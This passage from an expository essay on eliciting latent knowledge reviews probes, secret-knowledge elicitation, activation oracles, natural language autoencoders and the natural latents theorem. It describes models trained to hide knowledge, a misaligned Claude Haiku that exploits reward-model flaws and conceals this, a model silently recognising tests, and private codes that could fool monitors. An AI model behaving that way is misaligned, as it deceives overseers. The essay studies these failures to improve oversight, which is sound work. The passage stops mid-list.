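Mallen and colleagues got better results by recording how the probes at every layer normally responded to Alice's easy questions and flagging any case that looked unusual. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, even though they were built without any of Bob's questions. A detector like this could warn the SmartVault's owner that the predictor is working in an unfamiliar way, but it can't show where the diamond is.

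These models may not closely resemble ones that would be dangerous. Most of the training adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have left the original knowledge unusually intact. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the best methods recovered 69% on the harder test instead of 76% (this comparison left out the largest model). A system that had learned from the start to satisfy someone like Bob might keep less of the truth in a readable form, or might never work it out.

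Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later gave models something more specific to hide. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, they trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. In one family, the models replied as if they knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. The most helpful techniques for an AI auditor had the model continue a text that the auditor had begun, which required no access to the model's internals.

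### Censored language models

Planted secrets may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies language models from Chinese developers, which often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or give false answers about them. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the information. The researchers chose 90 questions that one of the models often got wrong, and used GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, to list more than 1,500 relevant facts.

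They first tried to get the facts by questioning. They collected ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. They then tested ways of detecting false answers and scored them by balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recovered by ordinary questioning | 69% | 26% |
| Facts recovered by the best method | 86% | 73% |
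| Facts recovered from the uncensored model | 98% | 98% |
| False answers detected: the model judges its own answers | 86% | 83% |
| False answers detected: probe | 71% | 83% |
| False answers detected: the uncensored model judges | 92% | 96% |

For the smaller model, the best questioning method was to fine-tune it first on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. None of that training mentioned the censored topics, so the additional facts must have already been stored in the model. Questioning also worked on much larger models, raising the share of facts recovered from 26% to 92% in a version of DeepSeek-R1.

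When the smaller model judged one of its own answers as though another model had written it, its balanced accuracy was 83%. Surprisingly, this fell to 34%, worse than guessing, when the researchers asked it directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate. A model's report about itself can therefore fail to reveal information that a slightly different question brings out.

The probes had learned from pairs of identical true statements, where the only difference was whether the user had asked for accurate or inaccurate information, so it's impressive that they worked on censored topics at all. But the larger model's probe would raise many false alarms, since it flagged 43% of truthful answers as well as 86% of untruthful ones. The smaller model's probe flagged only 3% of truthful answers but missed nearly a third of the untruthful ones.

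Casademunt and colleagues also found that techniques that work on planted secrets don't always work on censored models. Earlier studies had got good results by having a model continue the user's side of a conversation, but on the larger censored model this reduced the share of facts recovered from 69% to 54%.

### Knowledge that people can already express

These experiments are good evidence that a model's activations, and sometimes its answers to the right questions, can reveal information that it normally withholds. This matters for safety because an AI system could do a lot of damage by concealing ordinary facts. The quirky models also show that a probe trained on inputs that a model answers honestly can still work on inputs that it answers dishonestly.

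However, an expert simulator could pass almost all of these tests. Bob's sums are wrong, but any competent person could correct them. People outside China have written at length about Tiananmen Square, and the language models learned about it from text. A probe that tracked "what a well-informed person would say" would be right about both. The tests separate truth from what the model says, or from what one character or government wants it to say, but not from the best human opinion.

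One experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* comes closer to testing such a case. The task was to guess from a blog post whether its author was a man or a woman, which language models do far better than people. The dataset included the correct answers, and human judgements differed from them. Neither prompts based on people's unreliable labels nor ordinary commercial training brought out the model's full ability. But "man" and "woman" are familiar human concepts, so the model needed no new ones to answer.

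In all these cases, the knowledge was already expressible in human terms, so the researchers only had to pick out the right feature from among others that people could also understand. Their success is weaker evidence that anyone could build "the diamond is in the room" out of variables with no human names.

Othello would allow a small test of both difficulties at once, since a reporter has to translate the network's "mine" and "yours" into colours, and experimenters know the true position after every move. The colour labels could come from a person who never notices diagonal captures. Researchers could train a reporter only on positions where this oversight makes no difference, then test it on positions where it does. A direct translator would report the true colour, while a human simulator would replay the game without the diagonal captures and repeat the labeller's mistake.

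## Translating activations into sentences

The Othello reporter would only have to name the colour of a disc. The newest reporters are language models that take another model's activations as input and write about them in ordinary English. Activation oracles answer questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, while natural language autoencoders write a description without being given a question.

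### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, started with a copy of the target model, the one whose activations they wanted to read, and trained the copy to answer questions about those activations. A typical prompt is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first three question marks are placeholders. At each one, the researchers add an activation vector v from the target to the oracle's own activations h, after rescaling v to the length of h:

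h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the oracle continues from (3, 9).

The training set contained about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true;
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

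Researchers can check the answers in these cases against text or labels they already have. To see whether the oracles could do more, Karvonen and colleagues tried them on the secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues. Twenty of these models each give hints about a different secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On models that secretly follow a coded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. The secret words appeared nowhere in the prompts, so the oracle must have found them in the activations.

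The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained some oracles and found that simple rewording of the questions changed their scores by about 10%. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently told an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

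### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, therefore preferred a method that needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that a passage of English replaces the list of dictionary entries. It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z into an estimate ĥ of the original. Training makes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

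FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructor) ÷ (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. An advantage over oracles is that nobody has to know what the activations mean. But a verbaliser that started as a plain copy of the target wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to read a text up to some point and list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. This initial training gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style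 helped keep the text readable.

One test of the method was an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its trainers had taught it about supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI answers during training, then taught it to exploit them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's many odd habits without seeing the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

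The verbaliser in this audit began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained the planted knowledge. The setup is fair, because auditors of a real model would start the same way. But it leaves open whether a given sentence came from the activations or from the verbaliser's own weights.

### What a good round trip proves

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text describes it correctly. In their example, an explanation lists apologetic words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the remark about bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that the reconstructor treats the same way, would not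 change the reconstruction score.

A toy encoding for the SmartVault shows how serious this problem could be. In it, the predictor's activations are two numbers. The first is 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise.

| What happened | Activations | Honest text | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | (1, 1) | The diamond is in the room. | The diamond is in the room. |
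| Visible theft | (0, 0) | A thief has taken the diamond. | A thief has taken the diamond. |
| Undetectable theft | (0, 1) | A thief has taken the diamond and faked the picture. | The diamond is in the room, and it is raining. |

In the private code, the verbaliser mentions rain only after an undetectable theft, and the reconstructor learns to turn "raining" into (0, 1). Both codes rebuild every activation exactly, so both have an FVE of 1. After such a theft, an owner who reads the private code would wrongly conclude both that the diamond is safe and that the weather is bad.

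Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But the rain code would pass these tests, because a French paraphrase would still mention rain. Training might even favour such a code. The verbaliser would start out giving the human simulator's answer, because a summary of the footage would say that the diamond is in the room, and adding a remark about rain might be a smaller change than switching to a correct report.

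A high score doesn't even require a code if the important cases are rare. Suppose 1,000 nights include 900 quiet ones, 90 visible thefts and 10 undetectable thefts, and the verbaliser describes the undetectable thefts as quiet nights. The reconstructor then returns (1, 1) instead of (0, 1) for those ten nights, so the average error is 10/1,000 = 0.010. Always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.172, so the FVE is 1 − 0.010/0.172 = 0.94, which is higher than any of the Claude autoencoders reached.

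Šekrst and Geld apply their argument to one of the best-known results. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. On both tests, the model never or almost never said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But that state might represent "this prompt looks artificial" instead of "I am being tested", and the checks would come out the same. This is the problem of H and V again, and here the verbaliser's output determines which name the state is given.

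They propose editing the text and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If changing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for that clause. If it does, researchers can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the clause implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had done something similar with a rhyme. The explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", so they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and "carrot" to "cheese") in the text and added the difference between the reconstructions to the model's activations. The model switched its rhyme about half the time.

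This test would also expose the rain code. Deleting "and it is raining" moves the reconstruction from (0, 1) to (1, 1). If researchers add the difference, (1, 0), to the predictor's activations, it should predict that a guard who walks in will find the diamond. That would show that the remark about rain carried information about the diamond. However, somebody would have to think of testing a seemingly innocent remark about the weather.

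### Checking explanations claim by claim

The argument shows what could go wrong, but how often it does is an empirical question. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied it in July 2026 by changing one claim in an explanation at a time and measuring the reconstruction again. The score was

r = (c − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

where c is the cosine between the real and rebuilt activations, and the floor is the average cosine for mismatched pairs. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if replacing it with a false alternative lowered r by more than a threshold. With a floor of 0.50, for example, a claim that moves c from 0.92 to 0.88 moves r from 0.84 to 0.76, which would count as grounded at a threshold of 0.05.

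On a publicly released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the explanations had an average r of 0.84. Yet only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at that threshold, and about 4% at a threshold of 0.02. The real share is probably higher, because a control detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. But the score stayed high after paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject and hardly at all on particular facts. Probes also recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many of the facts therefore seem to have been missing from the activations, with the verbaliser supplying guesses instead.

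Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found much the same in the explanations for Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details. After a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, an explanation named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers read explanations for themes and trust a claim more when it recurs at several nearby tokens.

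Dingeto found actual private codes in a simpler setting, where small models processed stories and marketplace listings built from templates. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on wording that was false. One code used a detail from text that the target model had not yet processed, so the activations could not have contained it. Dingeto exposed the codes with a second reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbaliser's output. With the original reconstructor, 53–89% of the coded claims were grounded, but with the new one only 8–23% were, while true claims kept their grounding. The same test would expose the vault code, because a new reconstructor would interpret "raining" as a description of the weather. Dingeto's systems were tiny and had a fixed vocabulary, and nobody has shown such codes in the Claude autoencoders, so it is sensible to check those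 autoencoders with a new reconstructor but premature to assume that they use private codes.

Dingeto's solution is to retrain the target model so that a simple probe can always read chosen content. In the template experiments, the codes then disappeared. On a small real language model, the verbaliser's stated words were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% without retraining. But researchers must choose the content in advance and have correct labels for it, so the method only protects concepts they can already name and check.

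### Is the text about the model or its input?

A verbaliser can also score well by working out what the target was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on most of their tests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that read the activations at 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its explanations typically copied about 11 tokens in a row from the input, compared with about three for the ordinary design.

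So a convincing test needs something the target cannot repeat from its input. Bazzani and Mossing asked the open model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. They gave it either the original text or an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations while it read that text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. This is good evidence that the activations contained information that Qwen did not report when answering from the text alone. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so these tests would show little about a model like that.

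In another of their tests, the task was to identify why the model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. Sometimes the square misled it, and sometimes it would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The visible text has the same form in both cases, so the difference lies in how the model reached its answer. Scores improved early in training but then levelled off, and none of the improved designs helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind. They cite a later experiment by Karvonen and others, in which autoencoders gave no advantage over reading the transcript when predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a problem for claim D, because a verbaliser can fluently write "the model did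 this because of the hint" even if the activations contain little information to support it.

### Blind spots and longer training

A reporter's output also depends on which layer the activations come from. In the audit of the misaligned Haiku, an autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle mentioned reward-model flaws, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described individual habits but never the motive behind them. Bazzani and Mossing similarly found that their basic autoencoder identified the secret words "snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag" more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it had been trained on. An auditor who used only the training layer could easily conclude that the model had no secret. Supplying activations from 28 layers at once reduced the problem.

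One would expect more training to help, since reconstruction keeps improving. Bazzani and Mossing followed several tasks over 500 training steps. All of them improved sharply in the first 100, but then they diverged:

| Task | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Finding a secret word | Improved for most of training |
| Naming a concept that researchers had added to the activations | Improved for most of training |
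| Guessing a blogger's age | Little change |
| Telling whether a hint caused a mistake | Little change |
| Guessing the period of a book | Declined |
| Naming the method used on a maths problem | Declined |

The declines probably occur because the reward depends only on reconstruction. An auditor may want a description of how the model solved a problem, but training will favour another sentence if it reconstructs the activations better. A rising FVE is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder is becoming more useful for any particular audit.

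Bazzani and Mossing trained for accuracy directly by adding a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used it throughout training, the verbaliser mostly learned to be vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the explanation had wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. With the judge, it described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that was likely at a university. Using the judge only for the last 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate with much less vagueness.

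### Concepts with no human name

All these tests concern things that English can express, such as a secret word, a writer's age or a test. A model concept that people lack is the harder case for ontology identification. Suppose the water-supply model tracks a quantity q that predicts the release of a toxin and combines temperature, acidity and the chemistry of a pipe lining. Engineers have no word for q, though it has a correlation of 0.9 with corrosion, and the verbaliser still has to write something in English.

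| What the verbaliser does | Example | Share of the variation in q that the text conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases q | "Warm, acidic water is reacting with this kind of lining" | Depends on the detail |
| Leaves q out | "A maintenance plan for a pipe network" | None |
| Uses the nearest word | "The pipes are corroding" | 0.9² = 81% |
| Uses that word in a private sense | "The pipes are corroding" | Up to 100% for its own reconstructor |

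All four texts are fluent, and the last two can be identical. In the last case, the verbaliser describes the corrosion in stronger or weaker terms depending on q, and the reconstructor learns to decode "corroding" as q. Reconstruction would then be very accurate, but an engineer reading the text would inspect the pipes for corrosion and might approve a lining that doesn't corrode but still releases the toxin.

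The overall FVE is not enough to tell which of these happened. If q accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, leaving it out lowers the FVE by only 0.01, whereas the Claude autoencoders leave 0.2–0.4 unexplained. Readable output also does not show that the model thinks in human concepts, because the researchers imposed the English. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the text became garbled even though reconstruction improved.

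Researchers could use a fresh reconstructor to help distinguish the ordinary sense of "corroding" from a private one. They could also examine the part of the activations missing from the reconstruction, h − ĥ. If changing that part makes the model approve different linings, the explanation has left out something that affects the model's decisions, perhaps a concept that is not on the human list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model cannot put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor.

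### Why auditors use these tools anyway

These limitations matter less when investigators use the text as a lead. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Explanations of its activations kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They probably wouldn't have known what to ask an oracle to discover this. The explanations didn't need to be trustworthy, because researchers could check their suspicion against the training data.

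Computation is a practical limit, because an autoencoder generates several hundred tokens for each activation vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over many tokens to reduce this computation. Averaging helped reveal when Qwen had made up a result for an impossible task, because signs of the fabrication were spread across the false passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at a single token.

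Anthropic has since made this kind of work more central. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and towards safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. The long-term aim had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. The shift had also become more urgent because models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a year before Anthropic's announcement.

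Translation tools are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This use seems reasonable. When a monitor is meant to detect signs of a cover-up, people already have words for what it should find, and investigators can check its alarms against what the model did. But if the text describes an undetectable theft from the vault as an uneventful night, there is no alarm for the owner to check.

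## When mathematics guarantees that a concept can be translated

The vault's owner needs a reason to think that a match found on ordinary nights will also hold on a night that nobody can check, and more measurements on ordinary nights won't provide one. But if there are only a few good ways to describe the world, any capable predictor might arrive at something like "diamond" and use it as people do, even in cases they have never seen. Wentworth and Lorell have proved a theorem about when a translation between two systems' concepts must exist.

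### Would a powerful AI share human concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broad version of this hope. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is running, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving, because the effects of those movements are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. A dog chasing the cat needs only the same two facts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique, summarizes the hypothesis as saying that "a wide variety of cognitive systems" will converge on similar abstractions. It is hard to say what would refute this, because it allows some systems not to converge.

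John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, thinks it accounts for most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects it, and quotes Yudkowsky's earlier description of AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth gives the view he attributes to Yudkowsky a weight of about 10–20%. If it is right, he thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable, because an AI could not represent what people meant by their instructions. He would also expect a faithful translation of human concepts into the AI's own terms to be very long, so developers would need great precision to get it right.

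Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the line Wentworth had quoted. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected more mismatch in concepts related to actions, and most of all in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example was the concept "easy to understand", which depends on the thinker's effort. An AI that has no such thing as effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He put human values in this reflective group, so he and Wentworth may disagree much less about "diamond" than about "harm".

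Lucius Bushnaq answered that an AI that predicts people has good reason to represent their values, because those values affect what they do. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in predicting students' mistakes. Another commenter thought one could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand by studying it from the outside. These replies suggest that a capable AI is more likely to have the information somewhere. But an AI could also predict behaviour from a model of what people believe and say, so it might not keep their values in a form that is easy to find.

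### The natural latents theorem

Suppose a person and an AI both predict two observations, X and Y, such as the states of two parts of a container of gas. The person explains what X and Y have in common with a concept C, and the AI with some unknown variable M. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both give the same probability to every combination of X and Y. They also assume that X and Y are independent given M:

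P(X, Y | M) = P(X | M) × P(Y | M)

This condition, called mediation, means that M accounts for everything X and Y have in common. They assume the same of C. The person can then be certain that C is a function of M, whatever M is, exactly when anyone who knew X alone or Y alone could work out C:

C = f(X) = g(Y)

This second condition is redundancy, and a variable that meets both is a natural latent.

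To prove this when C is either "yes" or "no", fix a value of M and let p be the probability that C is "yes" given that value. Since X and Y are independent given M, so are f(X) and g(Y), and the probability that f(X) is "yes" and g(Y) is "no" is p(1 − p). But f(X) and g(Y) always agree, so p(1 − p) must be 0, and p is either 0 or 1. Each value of M therefore determines whether C is "yes" or "no".

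Redundancy is necessary because an AI could use X itself as its latent variable. X and Y are independent given X, since nothing about X is left to vary with Y. If C depends on something that X doesn't reveal, nobody can translate C into this AI's terms. The same argument applies to an AI that uses Y. A concept that translates into every possible M must therefore be readable from X alone and from Y alone.

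The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Any fairly large part of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature. In a simple gas, an estimate from the speeds of five atoms is typically off by about 37%, and one from a million atoms by about 0.08%. Once someone knows the temperature, the motions of the atoms in one part reveal almost nothing more about those in another, if the parts aren't too close together. An AI that accounts for what large parts of the gas have in common must therefore have variables that determine the temperature, even if its designers never mentioned it.

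Many statistical models meet only the first condition. For example, a psychologist may explain the correlation between maths and reading scores with a factor called general ability. The scores may be independent given ability, but a maths score alone is only a rough guide to it, and another psychologist could predict the same scores with a different factor. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) discusses how such factors remain indeterminate even after researchers have fixed the choice of axes. Natural latents avoid this problem because if C and M are both natural latents, each is a function of the other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* suggests that this makes them natural concepts for agents to converge on when trying to communicate.

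### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows errors. The error in reading C from X is H(C | X), the average uncertainty about C that remains once someone knows X. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. If this error is at most r for both X and Y, and X and Y are independent given M to within d bits, then

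H(C | M) ≤ d + 2r

In the worked example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, with every possible bias equally likely. X and Y are the two batches, M is the bias, and C is whether heads or tails won in the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so d is 0. The two batches nearly always have the same winner unless the coin is close to fair. Since 1,000 flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, the winner is in real doubt only when the chance of heads is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which happens about 6% of the time. The full calculation gives an r of 0.058 bits, so the bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

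"Heads won" isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out how often heads came up, which the two batches also share. The proof still works, because it uses only the redundancy of C and the mediation of M. This is useful for broad concepts like harm. "Somebody came to harm" leaves out most of what a hospital's records and a water company's sensors share, such as the date and the chemical involved, but that alone doesn't prevent a guaranteed translation.

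However, a small average error can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a thief can fake the SmartVault's camera picture but overlooks a scale under the pedestal:

| | Nights out of 1,000 | Camera | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 900 | Diamond | Diamond |
| Visible theft | 90 | No diamond | No diamond |
| Theft with a false picture | 10 | Diamond | No diamond |

Let X be the camera picture, Y the scale reading, and C "the diamond is in the room". The scale always reveals C. The camera is wrong on ten nights, which leaves an average uncertainty about C of 0.08 bits, not much more than in the coin example. The theorem guarantees that any M that makes X and Y independent determines C to within 0.16 bits. But an AI whose only variable was the camera picture would be well within this bound and would still miss all ten thefts. The approximate theorem therefore gives the vault's owner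 a much weaker guarantee than the exact one does.

### What researchers would have to measure

To apply the theorem to a trained network, researchers would need to:

1. choose two parts of the data about which people and the network make the same predictions;
2. train a predictor to read the human concept from each part alone, and report how much uncertainty remains, with rare cases reported separately;
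3. find variables in the network that make the two parts independent, so that anyone who knows those variables gains nothing from one part when predicting the other.

A similarity score doesn't measure any of this, because two networks can group a thousand pictures in exactly the same way whether or not anyone could recover their concepts from half of each picture. The second step also needs correct labels, which are hard to get for cases people can't check. Without labels, researchers can still compare the two readings. If the camera reading suggests that the diamond is there and the scale reading suggests that it isn't, something is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a thief may have fooled both.

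Even if a concept passes, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. A network with 300 yes-or-no variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. The proof assigns a value of C to each state that can occur but gives no shorter rule for calculating it. The reporter may need a short rule to compete with a human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents, and that this is hard.

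The assumption that people and the AI make the same predictions is also least plausible in unusual cases. A predictor that has studied thousands of burglaries might expect the camera and the scale to disagree once in 100 nights, while the owner expects this once in 100,000. The theorem requires agreement only on the observations it is applied to, so researchers could leave out those on which the two disagree, but that might exclude burglaries.

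A concept can be translated successfully without meeting these conditions. In Othello, let X be the moves so far and Y the moves still to come. If players choose at random from the legal moves, X and Y are independent given the board and whose turn it is. X determines the board, but Y doesn't determine the colour of every disc. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a network that predicts moves will represent the whole board. Such a network could ignore discs that no longer affect which moves are legal. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless found nearly the whole board in their network.

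### Testing "harm" and "what the user wants"

The answer depends heavily on which parts of the data one compares:

| Concept | Two parts of the data | Does each part reveal the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| How much toxin is in a water main | Samples from two districts it supplies | Yes, closely |
| H: somebody comes to harm | The company's sensor readings and hospital records | Often for a chlorine leak, but not for the slow toxin |
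| V: a careful reviewer would conclude that somebody came to harm | Two complete summaries of the same records | Yes |
| What a user generally wants | Messages from two different months | Roughly, if the user's wants are stable |
| What a user means by one message | That message and everything else they have written | Often only the message does |

The concentration of a toxin behaves much like temperature, but harm doesn't, because its traces differ from case to case. A chlorine leak shows up in the sensors and at the hospital within hours. With the slow toxin, the sensors register nothing and the doctors blame other causes, so neither part reveals H. People also disagree about borderline cases, so the function f that maps the records to harm may depend on who labels the cases.

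V passes more easily than H, which is awkward for ontology identification. Anyone with a complete summary of the records can work out what a careful reviewer would conclude from them, even when that conclusion is wrong. If two cameras in the vault show the same false picture, either one is enough to tell that viewers will think the diamond is safe, but neither shows that it is gone. The guarantee therefore covers the concept that a human simulator uses, but not the one that the owner wants.

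The guarantee is more likely to cover a user's stable preferences. A manager's emails from March and from June might each show that the manager wants safe water at a low price, much as each batch of flips shows a coin's bias. But the emails may reveal nothing about how the manager would weigh a risk they have never heard of. The guarantee is even less likely to cover what somebody means by a single message, because there may be no second source of evidence. An AI could create one by asking a follow-up question.

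### Objections and later work

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's programme two years before the 2025 theorem. They objected that many of its results held only in infinite limits. The newer theorem largely deals with this by including explicit error terms, but two of their other objections still apply.

The first concerns how a system stores information. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If an AI stored C only in a form scrambled by such a function, C would still be a function of M and the theorem would hold, but nobody could carry out the translation.

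The second is that redundancy depends on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall, at positions 1 and 2 or at −2 and −1. Either position reveals the side. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their midpoint and the difference between their positions. The difference is −1 on both sides, so only the midpoint, 1.5 or −1.5, reveals the side. Wentworth replied that the physical world favours some divisions over others, since things mostly interact with what is near them. That seems reasonable for gases and diamonds, but it's less clear what would correspond to physical distance for a concept like harm.

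Part of the theory has also needed repair. Wentworth and Lorell sometimes use a looser, "stochastic" version of redundancy, which allows a latent variable to contain irrelevant noise. *A visual guide to natural latents* explains the conditions in terms of mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another. In the stochastic version, once X is known, Y must reveal nothing more about the latent variable, and vice versa. This version is easier to test for in a dataset, because researchers can look for three variables of which each makes the other two independent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, a noise-free one exists that is nearly as good, but one step was invalid. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, reported partial results from an attempt with Jeremy Gillen to prove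 the claim another way, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. The 2025 theorem doesn't depend on this result, since it uses the noise-free condition throughout.

A more ambitious extension is condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. A natural latent is a single variable that every observation reveals, but most concepts apply only to some observations. For example, a storm may affect every incident report in a city, while a chlorine leak may affect only two. In condensation, each latent variable belongs to a particular group of observations. For any set of observations, the entropies of all the latent variables that contribute to it, each conditional on the broader variables, add up to at least the entropy of the set. In a perfect condensation, the two are equal for every set.

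*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) gives the example of 36 points that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does perfectly on the whole set but badly on most subsets. A model with variables for the groups, the clusters and the clusters' shape does well on most subsets. If two agents both have perfect condensations, their concepts correspond, provided we count each concept together with the broader ones above it. The natural latents result is a special case. When a condensation is imperfect, information can leak into neighbouring concepts, and the guarantee covers a larger bundle of concepts.

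These theories have hardly been tested on large networks. *Research directions in condensation* works with biased dice, and its author would like better-developed examples. By early 2023, Wentworth had run some fairly simple checks of an earlier version of his theory on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Gröger and colleagues found that vision and language models share nearest neighbours, which fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, but this is indirect evidence because they did not test mediation or redundancy.

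### Could a few correct answers fix a concept everywhere?

Another approach is to hope that a good enough learning method could extend a human concept from easy cases to all the others. Suppose a method takes a predictor and a finite set of correct answers from easy cases, and produces a reporter with two guarantees:

- It never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- It correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

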